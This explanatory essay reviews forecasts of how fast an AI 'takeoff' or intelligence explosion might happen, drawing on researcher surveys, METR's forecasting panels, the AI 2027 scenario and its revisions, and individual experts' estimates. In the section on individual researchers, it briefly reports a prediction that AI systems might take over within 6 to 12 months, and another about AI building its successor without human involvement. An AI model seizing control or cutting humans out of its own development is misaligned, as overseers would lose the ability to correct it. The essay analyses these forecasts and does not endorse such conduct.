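The argument in the last row is that if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In the survey's wording, this feedback "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Someone can accept that this could happen without expecting it to, which may be why the argument got about even odds while a dramatic speed-up within two years got only 20%.

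The researchers were also more divided than "about even" suggests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 12% of respondents found the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely.

None of these surveys asked how long a takeoff would last, but we can estimate it roughly. If the probability of vastly better AI rises in a straight line from 10% after two years to 60% after thirty, it reaches 50% after about 24 years. The same method gives about 19 years for Müller and Bostrom's survey. So the typical researcher seems to have expected a takeoff of about two decades, with a 10% chance of one shorter than two years.

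Different wording might have made that two-decade estimate much shorter. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some people how many years it would take for human-level AI to become 50% likely, and asked others how likely it was by certain fixed dates. The first group's answers put human-level AI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the second group's. The takeoff questions all used fixed periods, so if wording has the same effect there, asking "how many years?" could have halved the estimate.

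Other changes in wording affect the answers even more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes AI Impacts' fourth survey, which collected answers in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026. The researchers surveyed gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. The two dates should be close together, and the survey's authors don't know why they are 56 years apart. A wording effect that large could easily be larger than any difference between a fast takeoff and a slow one.

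Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of GPT-4, the expected date for human-level AI moved 12 years closer, but the median answers about takeoff after that point did not change. That may be reasonable, because a system can arrive sooner without then improving faster. But 10%, 20% and 80% are also the kind of round numbers people give when they have not thought much about a question.

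According to Portfolio, the fourth survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. Those researchers know the most about how much AI helps with AI research, though they also have the most to gain from its success.

Interviews give people more room to explain themselves, but the definitions can still be loose. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI quickly developing better AI, which does the same faster still, until its abilities grow "beyond our comprehension". That description includes no timescale, so two researchers could both expect an explosion while one had six months in mind and the other ten years.

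### Forecasting panels

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. They defined this as a two-year period before 2029 with as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%.

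The threshold is higher than it sounds. Suppose that in the earlier period computing power for training grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. Effective compute then grew 13.5-fold a year, and progress three times as fast would require:

13.5³ ≈ 2,460-fold a year

Both groups thought growth in the supply of computing power was unlikely to speed up much. If the supply kept growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 547-fold a year instead of threefold, which is nearly six times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

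METR also asked how the answers would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their forecast to 18% and the experts raised theirs to 20.5%, so this result would remove most of their disagreement about acceleration. Success on day-long research tasks would hardly have changed either group's forecast, since many of them already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters still doubted it.

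The two groups disagreed far more about how an acceleration would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters pointed to physical limits and human intervention, so their doubts were mostly about impact takeoff.

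These medians are not very reliable, because there were only 18 participants and some seem to have misunderstood the question. But events since then make 8% look low. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Multiplying the two gives a pace about 3.6 times that before April 2024. But only one company's data show the second increase, and it would have to last for two years to count.

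The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of AI experts. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents a round of questions about whether AI will speed up its own development. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Portfolio notes that the median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

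The institute asked its panel what share of members would say, in 2030, that events had most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. This is a prediction about experts' opinions, but the institute first reported it as if it were the probability of the scenario. It corrected this after a critic objected.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI does research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027, then runs open-ended research on thousands of chips, and by the end of the year is improving itself faster than people can follow. It reaches human level in the middle of 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028.

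Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, though his median had moved to 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, reports that other team members had later medians and expected slower automation. He suggests reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would go at least that fast about one time in five.

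The estimate that takeoff would last about a year rests partly on AI researchers' answers when asked how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra chips. Most said somewhat faster, and these small gains compounded in the team's calculations. The estimate depends heavily on their size. If superintelligence is ten years of human-paced research away, an average speed-up of ten would reach it in one year, but a speed-up of three would take more than three years.

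In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model starts from an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and ends with superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), by the Japanese technology editor 一色, gives the model's representative dates for these milestones as May 2031 and July 2034. The gap of a little over three years is much longer than in AI 2027, though the gap between representative dates is not quite the same as the model's typical gap between the milestones.

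The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the model changed the group's views more than new evidence did. The dates from one model in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) had also moved later within weeks of the scenario's publication. Between April and May 2025, its median date for an AI better than the best human programmers moved from 2027 to 2029, and the upper end of its range moved from 2039 to 2052.

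Early in 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than the scenario, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). By November, his group's expectation had moved from 2027 to the 2030s and back to 2027 over 19 months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's latest update as *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

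The reversal followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says he thinks such updates go in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far below 50%. He also points out that with exponential growth, small differences in acceleration change the dates dramatically.

HotNews.ro also quotes two critics of AI 2027. Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said such a scenario would need AI with many more practical skills, and that the world's "enormous inertia" would delay complete social change. Murray's objection is stronger, but it applies more to the scenario's effects on society than to research inside a company.

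A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If it needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is only about a third. This is a reason to use AI 2027 to think through how a takeoff might unfold, but not to estimate its probability.

### What individual researchers expect

The most prominent recent warning of an intelligence explosion is a September 2026 paper by Chan and 21 colleagues. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They say that automated AI research "might soon trigger one" but give no probability. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that they also consider it far from certain. The paper's seventeen-month example shows only what would follow if r kept its estimated value.

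In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Clark gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI would build its successor with no human involvement. We can't infer from this forecast alone how fast AI would then improve, because progress slows down even under full automation if r is below 1.

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual. Zvi reports that in November 2026 Christiano said AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that developers should pause. The two views are compatible, since gradual change can also be quick.

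Many other researchers think today's methods will not get that far. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than half thought AI would need a breakthrough to reach general human-level ability, and that 69.6% thought it would need one to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence needs a discovery that human-level AI does not, takeoff has to wait for that discovery, unless human-level AI makes it itself. A quarter of those surveyed thought AI could already improve itself with minimal human help.

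Several of these forecasters have money or careers at stake. AI companies attract investment partly because investors expect their systems to become far more powerful, and Clark and Pachocki help run two of them. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, says that the 22 authors wrote in a personal capacity and that Dawn Song, listed in the paper under her university, is also a vice president at Meta. One AI 2027 contributor's fund invested in Anthropic. These interests are a reason for caution, but they do not all favour the same conclusion. The 22 authors ask governments to consider compulsory reporting and limits on automated research, which could cost their employers a lot.

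### How far to trust the forecasters

Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to be "in 25 years or so", no matter when someone asks. The surveys imply a takeoff of two decades, which is uncomfortably close to that figure.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which people predicted AI progress in 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Its median date for AI to surpass humans at every cognitive task was 2030, so its accuracy on benchmarks might seem to support people who expect fast change.

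Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI soon and those who expected it much later had predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well, so that year's results do little to support either timeline. Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades, and Kokotajlo, who expects it within years, can agree on next year's test scores. They disagree about what happens when AI takes over AI research, which a year of ordinary progress cannot settle.

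Experts have disagreed widely even about single achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. In 2026, OpenAI claimed that AI had solved one. If the proof is correct, the sceptical quarter underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, though mathematics is easier to check than most work.

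Nobody has a track record of forecasting takeoff itself. Weather forecasters can check hundreds of times a year whether events they give a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Takeoff would happen once, and most of the survey questions apply only after human-level AI exists. If AI then became superintelligent within two years, that would not prove that the researchers who said 10% had judged badly, because unlikely things happen. People might not even agree on the result, since Chan and colleagues admit that there is not yet a precise test for whether an intelligence explosion has occurred. METR's question about a threefold acceleration comes closest to such a test, and its deadline is the end of 2028.
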